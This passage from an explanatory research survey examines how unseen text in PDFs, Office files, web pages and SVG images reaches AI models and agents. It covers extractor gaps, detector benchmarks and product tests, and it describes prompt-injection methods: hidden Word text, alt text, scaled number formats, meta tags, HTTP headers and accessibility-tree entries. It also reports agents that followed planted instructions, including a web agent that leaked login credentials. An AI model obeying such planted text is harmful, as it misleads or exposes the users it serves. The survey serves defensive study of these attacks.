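Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026), who also studied how PDF parsers and human readers differ, argue that security-sensitive software should render each page as an image and read it with computer vision. Gemini's results on short files support this, but the 120-page result shows that the protection lasts only if the service renders every page of every document. Rendering also doesn't protect against instructions in the pixels, such as the near-white text in DeepKeep's images.

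A customer can rarely tell which extractor a product uses. Adobe's desktop Acrobat and its online extraction service have different gaps. In one test, Kimi's web chat displayed a work log that named a particular PDF library, but the final answer did not match that library's output. Testing a product is more reliable than going by its name. Liu and Ming built a four-page PDF whose extracted text is different for each of the 16 programs in their study. An auditor could upload such a file and see which program's output the result resembles. They caution that in a commercial product this identifies a type of behaviour, not an exact program or version.

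The researchers reported their findings to all seven companies before submitting the paper. They were still discussing them with the companies when they published it, and they do not treat the companies' replies as confirmation. Any of these services may have changed its extractor since March 2026, even if its model name is the same.

### Repeating a false claim and obeying an instruction

Liu and Ming's test shows that a false fact can get from a file to the user, because the model repeated the planted claim in its answer. They did not test whether a model would obey a hidden instruction. They state that the same gaps could carry one, but that whether the model follows or refuses it is a separate question. It has therefore not been shown that GPT-5.4's 21 gaps can be used to take over an agent.

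In an earlier study, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested 19 ways of hiding or distorting text on five data loaders, the programs that import documents into retrieval systems. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. That figure combines Word, HTML and PDF files and covers only the loading stage, before a model answers. The researchers then confirmed the problem in six complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants.

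*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 in which a model treated several hidden passages in one file differently. The experiment used two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked identical, each with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second PDF also contained text that was invisible on the page. One hidden passage contained instructions for an AI solver to identify its provider and version, another involved a cryptographic signature, a third contained instructions to give a phrase from *The Shining*, and the last was an ordinary sixth problem, a quadratic equation. The file also stored two of the visible questions in reverse order.

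Howard gave each PDF to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With the ordinary quiz, both solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem correctly.

Neither assistant followed the other hidden requests. They didn't write the phrase, comply with the signing request or visibly state which model they were, and they answered the visible questions in the printed order. Both mentioned the sixth problem's unusual position. Claude said it had found the problem only in the file's extractable text and answered it to be thorough. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to an AI as content, not instructions, and then solved the extra problem.

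The assistants had apparently learned to treat text that addresses an AI directly as untrustworthy. The sixth problem looked like part of the quiz instead, and the user had asked for the whole quiz. Howard argues that hidden content can change what an agent treats as its task without giving it a recognisable order. An extra algebra problem is harmless, but an agent that pays every item on an invoice might also pay a hidden extra one.

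The experiment ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, so it can't show how often this happens. Howard also didn't control how either product processed the PDF. Both answer sheets disclosed the discrepancy, so a teacher who read them would have learned of it. That safeguard is lost when an agent passes its result directly to another program.

### Detecting hidden instructions before extraction

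Many products screen content for prompt injection with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise hostile text, before passing it to the main model. An extractor has usually already reduced the PDF to plain text, so the classifier can't tell whether a sentence was visible on the page. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) measures how much this loss affects detection. It tests only detectors, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT, Claude or any other assistant obeys the hidden text.

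The benchmark contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, such as invoices, memos, forms and course handouts. A third of the files, 9,774, contain hidden instructions. The other 19,548 are harmless, and many are matched to an injected file from the same base document. Without this matching, a detector could learn to recognise side effects of the software that made the files. The researchers also kept all versions of a document together, so that no detector was trained on one version and tested on another.

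In a test on 2,919 PDFs, Meta's PromptGuard, a classifier that received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of the injected files. The researchers' own detector, which also used evidence from the file's structure, such as the position, size and colour of the characters, caught 971 of the 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms on the 1,946 harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.960 out of 1, compared with 0.390 for PromptGuard.

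Structural evidence alone was not enough. Two detectors that relied on it reached F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651, and a set of simple rules reached 0.623. A detector that used only word frequencies achieved a perfect score, which made the researchers suspicious. They rejected the result after finding that the detector relied partly on marker words their own software had inserted. They also checked the main detector by shuffling the labels and retraining it. Its F1 score fell to 0.500, as expected if the original labels contained a real signal.

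The comparison with PromptGuard is uneven because the combined detector had trained on files from the same generator as the test files, while PromptGuard is a general product. The researchers also tested the detector on hiding methods left out of its training. It did well on several, but on one it scored the injected file higher than its harmless twin only 42% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They conclude that PDF structure contains useful evidence, but do not claim that the detector would work on real documents or against attackers who adapt.

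False alarms would also matter more in an office than in the benchmark, where a third of the files were attacks. The detector flagged 4% of harmless files. If one PDF in a thousand contained a hidden instruction, the detector would raise about 40 false alarms for each actual attack.

### Titles, authors and other document properties

A PDF also has document properties, such as a title, author, subject, keywords and dates. A viewer may show the title at the top of its window, but the other properties usually appear only if the user opens a separate panel. Anyone who can edit the file can change any of these properties.

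There is no good public evidence that these properties reach ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini when someone uploads a PDF in the ordinary way. The three companies' guides to PDF input describe page images and extracted text but don't mention properties. This omission is weaker evidence than Anthropic's and OpenAI's explicit statements about image metadata, because a guide may leave out a detail. The large tests don't answer the question either. Liu and Ming note that earlier researchers had used metadata to carry attacks on PDFs and retrieval systems, but it is not one of their 25 gaps. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also leave it out.

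The evidence is better for retrieval systems. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, which companies use to index their documents, lists author, title, language and creation date among the fields that the indexer extracts from PDFs. It has worked this way for years, and Microsoft mentioned PDF title and author metadata when it announced the indexer as a preview. The indexer puts these fields in the search index, and the company's application determines whether to include them in a model's prompt with the retrieved passage.

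LlamaIndex, a popular framework for connecting documents to models, adds a document's metadata to the text it sends to the model, except for any fields the developer excludes. It includes only the metadata that the loader collected, which may not include the PDF's own properties. In one LlamaIndex example using a company's annual report, the model receives the page number and file name above the passage, but no title or author. Whoever sends the file also controls its name.

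On the tool path, the result depends on the commands the agent runs, as with EXIF fields. Common PDF libraries can print a file's properties, and an agent that needs to know who wrote a report has a good reason to request them.

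## Office documents: properties, alt text, notes and hidden content

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files have more room for unseen text than PDFs, and they store some visible content in a form that differs from what appears on screen. Li ranks them among the riskiest files that AI products accept. A plain text or CSV file contains little except the characters a person sees, whereas an Office file spreads its content over many linked parts that each program has to assemble.

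### Where an Office file keeps its text

Excel and PowerPoint files, like the Word report, are ZIP archives of linked XML files. Ecma International (2008), which publishes the standard, calls each file in the archive a part and the archive a package. Non-XML parts are generally images or embedded objects, according to Microsoft's *Overview of the XML file formats in Office 2010*.

Word follows a link from the report's main text to its footer, but some extractors don't. An Excel file stores each sheet in its own part and number formats in a separate one. A PowerPoint file stores each slide in its own part and speaker notes in further parts. The standard is more than 5,000 pages long, which helps explain why many extractors implement only some of it.

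People often share Office files without knowing everything in them. Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* explains how to find the rest, starting with document properties. Authors can fill in some properties, such as the title and subject, and Office maintains others, such as the name of the last person to save the file. Word, PowerPoint and Excel also keep comments and the names of the people who wrote them.

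Each program can hide content in different ways. Word can format text as hidden. Excel can hide rows, columns and entire sheets, and a workbook may keep a copy of the data behind a summary table. A PowerPoint file may contain notes, text boxes placed off the edge of a slide, and slides that the slide show skips. Pictures can also have alt text. Most of this content has an ordinary purpose. Hidden sheets often contain lookup tables for the visible ones, and blind readers depend on alt text.

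### What ten extractors read and what they drop

Documentation for extractors rarely specifies which of these places they read, so Li investigated ten widely used extractors. Li first searched the source code of several libraries for the names of the XML elements they can read. A conventional analysis misses most of these names because many libraries declare them in one place and use them indirectly elsewhere. Li's method took the declarations into account and found 179 elements for python-pptx, a library for PowerPoint files, compared with two using the conventional method.

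A library that can read an element may still leave it out of its output. Li therefore made test documents with a unique marker in each place, ran the extractors on them, and searched the output for the markers to see which places' text had been passed on. Li also recorded whether each place was visible in the human view.

In 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them, an extractor passed on text that a person doesn't see, and in the other 12, an extractor dropped text that a person does see. More than half of the 19 were in PowerPoint files, and eight of the 12 were in Word files. Each cell in the table gives the number of places where the extractor passed on unseen text, followed by the number where it dropped visible text.

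| Extractor | Word | Excel | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarkItDown | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 9 / 1 |
| Apache Tika/POI | 3 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| Unstructured | 1 / 6 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 1 |
| Docling | 1 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 1 |
| python-docx | 1 / 6 | – | – |
| docx2python | 2 / 4 | – | – |
| openpyxl | – | 4 / 3 | – |
| pandas | – | 3 / 3 | – |
| calamine | – | 3 / 3 | – |
| python-pptx | – | – | 7 / 1 |

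Tika extracted almost all the visible text, but also a lot of hidden text. python-docx extracted hidden text from only one place in a Word file, but it missed visible text in six places, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. A company that switches extractors to recover missing footers may therefore start passing hidden text to its model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, found the same trade-off a few months earlier. Two of them, Side Liu and Jiang Ming, also wrote the study of PDFs. The team used a language model to search the Office standard for features that might produce a divergence, then tested the candidates in Microsoft Office and 13 extraction programs. Of the 21 they confirmed, twelve were in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint. MarkItDown was exposed to 17 and Tika to 16, the highest totals.

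In their results, most programs passed on text that was in the main body of a document but hidden by a setting. All nine that handle Word files passed on hidden text, and six of the eight that handle Excel files passed on hidden sheets. Far fewer programs passed on text outside the main body. Only MarkItDown and pandoc, a general document converter, passed on the alt text of a picture in a Word file. For each of the 21 features, either at most a third of the programs for its format passed it on or at least two thirds did.

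Many AI projects depend on the same few extractors. Liu and colleagues traced the default settings of 16 popular open-source projects and found that four, including Microsoft's AutoGen, rely on MarkItDown. Eight others, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, read spreadsheets with openpyxl. Switching to another Word extractor may change much of what the model receives, but switching spreadsheet extractors usually changes less because most of them read both visible and hidden cells.

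### A stored million and a displayed thousand

An Office file can mislead a model even if it contains no hidden text. For example, Li's budget spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays it as $1,000. Cell B9 contains the stored total and a reference to a style. The style, in another part of the file, leads to a number format that divides the figure by a thousand for display. Excel applies this format, but an extractor may read only the cell. If a manager opens the file and approves $1,000, a model that prepares the payment from the extracted text may enter 1,000,000.

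Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors passed on the stored value, while the seventh, Tika, applied the format and returned $1,000. But Tika doesn't solve the problem in general. When Liu and colleagues tested other number formats, all eight of their spreadsheet programs, including Tika, passed on the stored value.

Spreadsheets with no malicious content carry a related risk. Accountants use this kind of format to show large sums in thousands, normally under a heading that explains the unit. The stored value of 1,000,000 is then the true amount, but a model that receives it with the heading "in thousands" could reasonably conclude that the budget is a billion.

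Formulas can also make the extracted text differ from what a user sees. A cell with a formula stores its last result so that programs can show it without recalculating. Excel recalculates when it opens the file, but an extractor that can't calculate formulas returns the saved result, which may be wrong. In one example from Liu and colleagues, Excel showed 57,299 and the extracted text contained 92,874. All eight spreadsheet programs returned the saved number.

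Extractors can return a slide's text in the wrong order, because PowerPoint stores text boxes as separate objects and the standard defines no order for reading them. Li made a slide with four boxes in two rows, which people would read row by row. Of five extractors, only Docling returned them in that order. The order can decide who owes what in a contract. One of Li's slides reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", and some extractors reverse the two parties.

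### How common these features are

Li searched 2,229 real files for the features behind these divergences. The files came from a research collection of government documents and from national open-data sites. Li counted a feature only if it contained text or changed a displayed value.

| File type | Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint (312 files) | Speaker notes | 71% |
| | Text off the slide | 5% |
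| | Hidden slide | 1% |
| Word (1,000 files) | Footer | 56% |
| | Header | 24% |
| | Footnote | 13% |
| | Text box | 12% |
| | Hidden text | 7% |
| Excel (917 files) | Number format that changes the value | 7% |
| | Hidden sheet | 6% |
| | Cell comment | 5% |
| | Hidden row | 5% |

A product that rejected every presentation with speaker notes would reject most presentations. Li concludes that a filter has to check whether the text the model receives differs from what a person sees, since notes or a footer alone don't indicate an attack.

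Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about simple filters. In their sample of 4,263 public files, 16 of the 21 features appeared in fewer than 2% of files of the relevant type. Hidden sheets and hidden text in Word were among these rare features, although Li found them in 6% and 7% of files respectively. The collections probably explain the difference, as government offices may use these features more than other authors do. An organisation that wants such a filter should therefore count the features in its own files first. Both studies agree that the presence of a common feature isn't enough to tell an attack from routine use. For Liu and colleagues, the common features included alt text and hidden columns.

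### Five documents and eight products

In October 2026 Li tested five documents on four chat assistants and four coding agents. All five documents were valid Office files that looked normal when opened, and none contained an instruction to the model.

The first document was a compliance report with two false claims that a reader would not see: that the company held a security certificate (in hidden text) and that a vendor had approval (in a picture's alt text). The second was a pump manual with the maximum safe pressure in the footer. The others were a spreadsheet with a scaled total, a slide about indemnity, and an audit report in which hidden letters turned the visible word "authorized" into "unauthorized" in the extracted text. All six Word extractors that Li examined join the pieces of a split word, which is normally correct because Word often splits words during editing.

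Li gave each document to each product ten times, for 400 trials in total. Li asked the chat assistants only to summarise the file, and gave the coding agents a task suited to the document, such as finding the amount due. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the false version without mentioning any discrepancy. The table shows the number of successes out of ten trials.

| Product | All trials | Number format | Unseen claims | Hidden letters | Missing footer | Slide order |
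|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude | 80% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 86% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Codex | 82% | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 24% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 22% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The documents misled the products in 64% of all trials and in 75% of trials with chat assistants. The number format was the most effective, succeeding in at least nine in ten trials against seven of the eight products. The hidden letters mostly worked on the same products as the unseen claims, since both depend on a product reading text that Office hides. ChatGPT resisted both, but the number format and the slide order misled it every time.

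The 64% is an average over five documents that Li designed to mislead these products, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary files do. Li used only one document of each kind in the main test because files had to be uploaded by hand through the chat assistants' websites. Another document of the same kind might have done better or worse.

The tests by Liu and colleagues reduce this concern. They built ten documents for each of their 21 features, using extracts from real financial reports, and tried all 210 on seven web chatbots. For every pairing of a chatbot and a feature, either all ten documents misled the chatbot or none did. They also sent each document ten times to four APIs, which repeated the planted fact in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the service. In 840 trials with the planted content removed, the same APIs never produced that fact.

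As in the PDF tests, both teams planted only false facts, so the results don't show that an Office file could make any of these products send an email or delete a file.

### Why two products from one company differ

The five documents misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. Google's products differed more, at 100% for Gemini and 22% for Antigravity. Li could see the coding agents' tool calls, which explain most of the differences among the agents.

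Copilot CLI and Codex usually worked from text returned by a standard extraction. Copilot CLI, for example, converted documents with pandoc and read spreadsheets with openpyxl. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and looked at its parts. An agent that unpacks the file can see the hidden letters, but also the setting that hides them. It can also find the footer in its own part and read the positions of text boxes on a slide.

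Unpacking the file helps only if the agent looks in the right place. Claude Code always found the pressure limit in the footer, but in all ten spreadsheet trials it reported the stored value of 1,000,000, although the cell displayed 1,000. Antigravity usually noticed that mismatch but never found the pressure limit. It used a smaller model than Claude Code, so the thoroughness of the inspection seems to have mattered more than model size.

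Some of the gap between chat assistants and agents may come from how their tasks were worded, since a request for a summary gives a model less reason to check a particular number than a direct question about the amount due. Wording can't explain the differences among the four agents, which all received the same tasks.

Other evidence points to the ingestion path. According to Liu and colleagues, the Claude app reads Office files with a published set of instructions and tools that uses openpyxl for Excel, pandoc for Word and MarkItDown for PowerPoint. When they tested Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in the app, all three repeated planted facts from the same 16 of the 21 features. The results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were also identical when both received files through OpenAI's interface. Z.ai gives the model name GLM 5.2 for both its website and its API, but the results from the two differed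 on five features.

The text a model receives can depend on the extractor's version. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of pandoc on a text box placed off the page. Version 3.8.3 omitted the text and version 3.10 included it every time. A routine software update can expose a model to new text even when the model and the product's name stay the same.

The companies' guides explain some of the omissions but few of the additions. OpenAI says its interface reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. A total in row 1,200 would therefore be missing from the rows the model receives. The guide doesn't mention hidden rows or sheets. OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* says the product puts some of the text from a Word or PowerPoint file directly into the model context and stores some for search. Hidden text in a long report may therefore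 have no effect on the answer to one question but appear in the answer to the next.

### The same text given to three models

The products don't show what they extract, so a wrong answer could in principle come from poor reasoning. Li ruled this out for four of the five documents by bypassing file ingestion and giving plain text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Each model also received a short question, such as whether an auditor had found that a data transfer was authorised. The text was what MarkItDown extracted from the misleading document in half the trials, and came from a clean document with the same visible content in the other half. Li left out the fifth document, a slide, because extractors put its contents in different orders.

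All three models gave the false answer in every trial with the misleading text and the right answer in every trial with the clean text. Only the text had changed, so it caused the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the spreadsheet's total against the individual items, but this didn't reveal the error because the extractor had also passed on the items' stored values, which added up to the total.

The choice of model may still matter outside this experiment. Li's prompt restricted the models to the extracted text, so they couldn't reopen the file or look at a picture of it. A model that can do so might discover the problem, as Li's test of Notion shows.

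### One Notion model that resisted everything

Notion is an application for notes and documents that lets users choose among models from several companies. Li imported the five documents and tested four models, again with ten trials for each document.

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed every trial. GLM-5.3-max failed on every document except the pump manual, and Grok-4.6-xhigh gave no misled answers. According to Notion's record of the models' steps, all four started with extracted text. Kimi and DeepSeek answered directly from it. Grok also had a vision model read the rendered document, which showed the footer and the $1,000 but not the hidden text. GLM did this only for the pump manual.

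The application was the same for all four models, so the choice of model made a difference, by changing the ingestion path. Grok detected the false certificate by using a second source that lacked the claim, not by reading more carefully. Li's proposed defence, Prism, likewise aims to give the model text that matches what a human reader sees.

Seeing the page doesn't always have this effect. In Liu and Ming's tests, models that received both the images and the text of a PDF often repeated the false text. A likely reason Grok succeeded is that it checked the extracted text against the rendered document, but Li tested only one version of one model in one application. Notion could also change which tools each model may use.

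### Which hidden fields the tests covered

Researchers have tested some kinds of unseen text in finished AI products and others only in extractors. Li's product tests put hidden text and alt text in the same document, so the published scores don't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues tested the two separately and found that Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek repeated false alt text from a Word file, while Gemini did not. Gemini's ten failures on Li's compliance report therefore probably came from the hidden text.

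| Unseen text | Do extractors pass it on? | Tested in AI products? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in Word | Yes, all nine tested by Liu and colleagues | Yes, and it misled most of the products Li tested |
| Alt text in Word | Two of nine | Yes, and it reached Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek |
| Hidden sheets in Excel | Six of eight | Yes, and they reached at least five of 11 websites and interfaces |
| Invisible objects on a slide | Five of six | Yes, and they reached at least five of 11 |
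| Speaker notes | Yes, including MarkItDown | No |
| Hidden slides | Yes, including MarkItDown | No |
| Comments | Yes, for Excel cells | Not in either study |
| Document properties | Neither study reports a result | No |

Speaker notes are the most important gap because they are common and several extractors read them. Liu and colleagues excluded them because PowerPoint shows them in a separate area. That is reasonable for someone editing the slides, but the audience at a presentation never sees the notes. A manager who approves a proposal after watching the slide show may not know about notes that a model later treats as part of the proposal.

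According to Microsoft, custom agents made with Copilot Studio can read comments in Word files but not in PowerPoint files, where support is still in development. Comments are useful to an agent because a reviewer's objection may matter more than the paragraph it concerns. However, anyone with permission to comment on a document can add text that the agent may read.

Li names document properties as a place where text can sit but reports no measurement, and they are not among the 21 features that Liu and colleagues tested. Neither study therefore shows whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot reads the title or author field of an uploaded Office file. Coding agents that unpack files can reach these fields. Unpacking helped Claude Code in Li's tests, but it could also bring a stranger's text from the author field into the model's context.

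## Web pages, SVG images and embedded scripts

Web pages also contain text that people don't see on the screen. If someone posts the holiday photo on a travel blog, a visitor sees a headline, a few paragraphs and the beach. The page's source also includes the photo's alt text, a description for search engines, the web designer's comments and several scripts. What a browsing agent reads depends on the form in which its software gives it the page.

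### Four forms of a web page

Raw HTML is the page's source, in which tags mark the headings, links and pictures. It includes everything in the file, so it can be very long. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines.

Cleaned text is what remains after a program removes the tags. Some programs produce Markdown instead, which keeps headings, links and often the alt text of pictures.

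The accessibility tree is a structured list that a browser builds for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. Each entry has a role, such as link, button or image, and usually a name. An image's name normally comes from its alt text. A button that shows only an icon may get its name from an ARIA label, which the page's author writes for screen readers. The weight field takes up only a few lines in the tree. In a sample tree from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the top entry gives the page's title and address, and images have their own entries.

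A screenshot shows the page roughly as a person sees it. It leaves out alt text and labels, but a model may be able to read text that is too faint or small for a person to notice.

| Part of the page | Raw HTML | Cleaned text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page title | Yes | Depends on the program | Yes | Only if it includes the browser's tabs |
| Meta tags, such as the description for search engines | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
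| Alt text | Yes | Often, in Markdown | Yes | Only if the picture fails to load |
| ARIA labels | Yes | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Comments and script source | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| Text that the browser doesn't display | Yes | Often | Usually not | No |
| Transparent or very faint text | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only if the model can make it out |

Many agents receive more than one form of a page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot, from browser-use agents, which also receive a numbered list of the page's interactive elements. Some software adds information from outside the page, such as the open-source agent Browser Use, which gives its model the current URL, the time and details of the open tabs, according to *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025).

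The accessibility tree takes little compute to process, but many websites lack good labels, so developers often combine it with screenshots. Better models may benefit from the full HTML source. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. Developers who switch to HTML also expose their models to comments and meta tags.

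### Tests of alt text, labels and meta tags

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) compared eight places to hide an instruction in a web page. They made 141 pages with one hidden instruction each and asked Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B to summarise them. Both models received the full HTML as well as the visible text. The hidden instructions changed about 29% of Llama's summaries and 16% of Gemma's.

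All the successes came from four of the eight places. Meta tags accounted for 17 with Llama and 6 with Gemma, comments for 12 and 7, transparent text for 10 and 9, and hidden scripts for 2 and 0. Alt text and ARIA labels had no successes, but that is weak evidence that they are safe, because an even split would have given each place only about 18 pages, and alt text is harder to overlook in an accessibility tree than in a long HTML file.

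*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) describes an attack on an agent that relied on the accessibility tree. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B and BrowserGym, an open-source framework. A search program optimised the planted text to trigger one particular action, such as clicking an advertisement. The researchers tested pages from five real websites with 200 different user requests each. On every site, the text triggered the chosen action at least 83% of the time.

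In another test, the agent gave away a username or password on six of eleven login pages that the search program had not used. The strings did not work on two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The search also requires access to the model's internals, so this attack mainly threatens agents that run on a known open model.

Instructions in ordinary language can work too. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi et al., 2026) tested agents that operate Android phones, where apps supply an accessibility tree much as web pages do. The test app showed harmless text on the screen and included an extra entry in the tree that the user couldn't see. The user asked for a summary of the visible content. The hidden entry contained instructions to open the phone's settings, find the software's build number and include it in the answer.

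With the agent framework MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 19 of 20 trials using the model Gemma 4 31B and 13 of 20 using Qwen 3.6 35B. With another framework, Mobile-Use, it succeeded in four of five trials with Gemma and two of five with Qwen. Qwen began to carry out the instruction in two more of those trials but didn't finish. Each setting had only five trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

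In half of the MobileRun trials, the model also received a screenshot, which did not show the hidden instruction. The attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the screenshot and 16 of 20 without it, so the models usually followed the instruction even when they could have noticed that it was missing from the picture. Similarly, in Liu and Ming's PDF tests, models often still relied on false text when they were also given page images.

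*RedTeamCUA* (2025) found that adding the accessibility tree to a screenshot made attacks less successful against nearly all the agents tested. It suggests that models recognise an injection more easily as text than in a picture. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result of the Android test, where the tree was the only source of the attack. In *RedTeamCUA*, attacks could already reach the agents through the screenshot, and the tree gave the agents a clearer copy of the injection.

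Page titles and meta tags can also mislead a model that is checking a page for fraud. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) made 2,000 fake login pages, gave four models the HTML, a screenshot and the address of each, and asked whether it was a phishing page. The models identified every page correctly when it contained no planted text. With planted text, GPT-5 failed on 39.9% of pages, Gemma 3 on 64.7%, Grok 4 Fast on 65.1% and Llama 4 Maverick on 84.7%. These figures include refusals and badly formatted answers, since either would disrupt an automatic filter.

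Text in metadata, comments and hidden elements generally worked better than text that the browser displayed. The most effective messages were false claims, for example that the page belonged to a university's security training. With the basic prompt, such claims succeeded against GPT-5 58.3% of the time and against Grok 97.3%. When Koide and colleagues changed only the address, GPT-5 still failed on 20% of pages.

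### Injections on the live web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest public survey of this practice. It covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, drawn from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject.

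The survey found 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The survey could find only known phrases in text, so it missed instructions that were worded unusually, written in most languages other than English, or contained in images.

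Just over half of the injections were in HTTP headers, short lines of information that a server sends before the page. Some website operators had created their own headers, such as X-AI and X-LLM, to address AI systems.

| Place | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| X-AI header | 6,535 | 572 |
| X-LLM header | 1,022 | 1,017 |
| Other headers | 330 | Not totalled |
| HTML elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 330 |
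| Structured data, mainly for search engines | 1,996 | 76 |
| Comments | 675 | 48 |
| Meta tags | 213 | 61 |
| Page titles | 8 | 7 |

None of the four usual forms of a page includes its headers. An agent reads them only if a tool prints the server's full response, so most browsing agents would never receive half of these injections. One operator or product may account for about half of the hosts in the survey, because a single template, which instructs the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly the number with an X-LLM header.

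Only 13 of the injections tried to extract secrets or a system's instructions. Khodayari and colleagues allowed an injection to have several objectives, so their counts overlap. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work from automated copying, and 3,096 tried to make AI visitors reveal themselves. A further 1,521 tried to improve the reputation of a product, website or person, including 48 that promoted a job candidate.

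Site operators placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample on their own sites. Most of the rest came from people who supplied content, such as job advertisements, to a platform, and under 2% came from ordinary users' comments and posts. Many operators seem to be trying to deter companies that copy their pages, but an agent working for an ordinary reader may receive the same text.

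People could see very few of these instructions. About 70% were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as headers, comments and meta tags. In January 2026, the researchers opened the pages that had injections in HTML elements. The page's design hid 2,703 of those 4,608 injections, often through low contrast or overlapping elements, and 236 were visible. Most of the others had disappeared by then.

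The injections rarely worked. The researchers tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages in four forms, for 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for both HTML and a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% for the server's full response. Small models followed the instruction in 8% of plain-text trials.

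The researchers argue that plain text is riskier because it removes the tags that show an instruction was hidden. This is plausible, but the rates don't measure only how well the models resist an instruction they have read. Models often failed to process the longer forms, with errors in 20.3% of HTML trials and 25.8% of full-response trials. The conversion to plain text, HTML or a snapshot may also have removed some injections before the model saw them, particularly those in headers.

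*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pages that a working browser agent had opened for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier or a phrase search selected about 1.1 million of these pages, and three AI models classified 58,036 of those as containing an instruction meant to divert an agent. The selection favoured suspicious pages, so the count doesn't show how common such pages are. But the collection includes emails and shared documents, which agents often read and which are mostly absent from public web archives.

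The researchers used these pages to build 38,675 test cases, including some from an earlier collection. Only 136 of them have the injection in alt text or an ARIA label. That count is weak evidence about real attacks, because the researchers required each injection to appear in the HTML, Markdown, accessibility tree and screenshot. If it was missing from one, they moved it elsewhere on the page. Alt text doesn't normally appear in a screenshot, so they would have moved many injections out of it.

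The original instructions succeeded against seven models in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. The researchers then had a program rewrite each failed instruction based on the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five models. The low rates in both studies are therefore partly due to the little effort put into most injections on the web.

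The form of the page also affected whether models could detect an attack. The open model GPT-OSS detected 73.7% of the attacks in the text form where it did best, and 87.7% when Chen and colleagues counted a warning on any of the three text forms as a detection. However, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had recognised the same injection in a separate test.

### SVG files as pictures and as text

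SVG is a common web format for logos, icons and charts. A JPEG stores pixels, but an SVG file is XML text that describes lines, shapes and words. A renderer draws the picture from this description. Opening the file in a text editor shows the XML, which may also include a title, a longer description, comments, metadata and scripts.

If the travel blog's logo is an SVG, a visitor sees a small palm tree, but a coding agent asked to change its colour will probably open the source and read all the text in it, including any comments and description. Anthropic and OpenAI don't list SVG among the image formats their programming interfaces accept, so an application must first convert the logo to a PNG or similar file to send it as a picture. The model then receives only the rendered image, without the comments or description.

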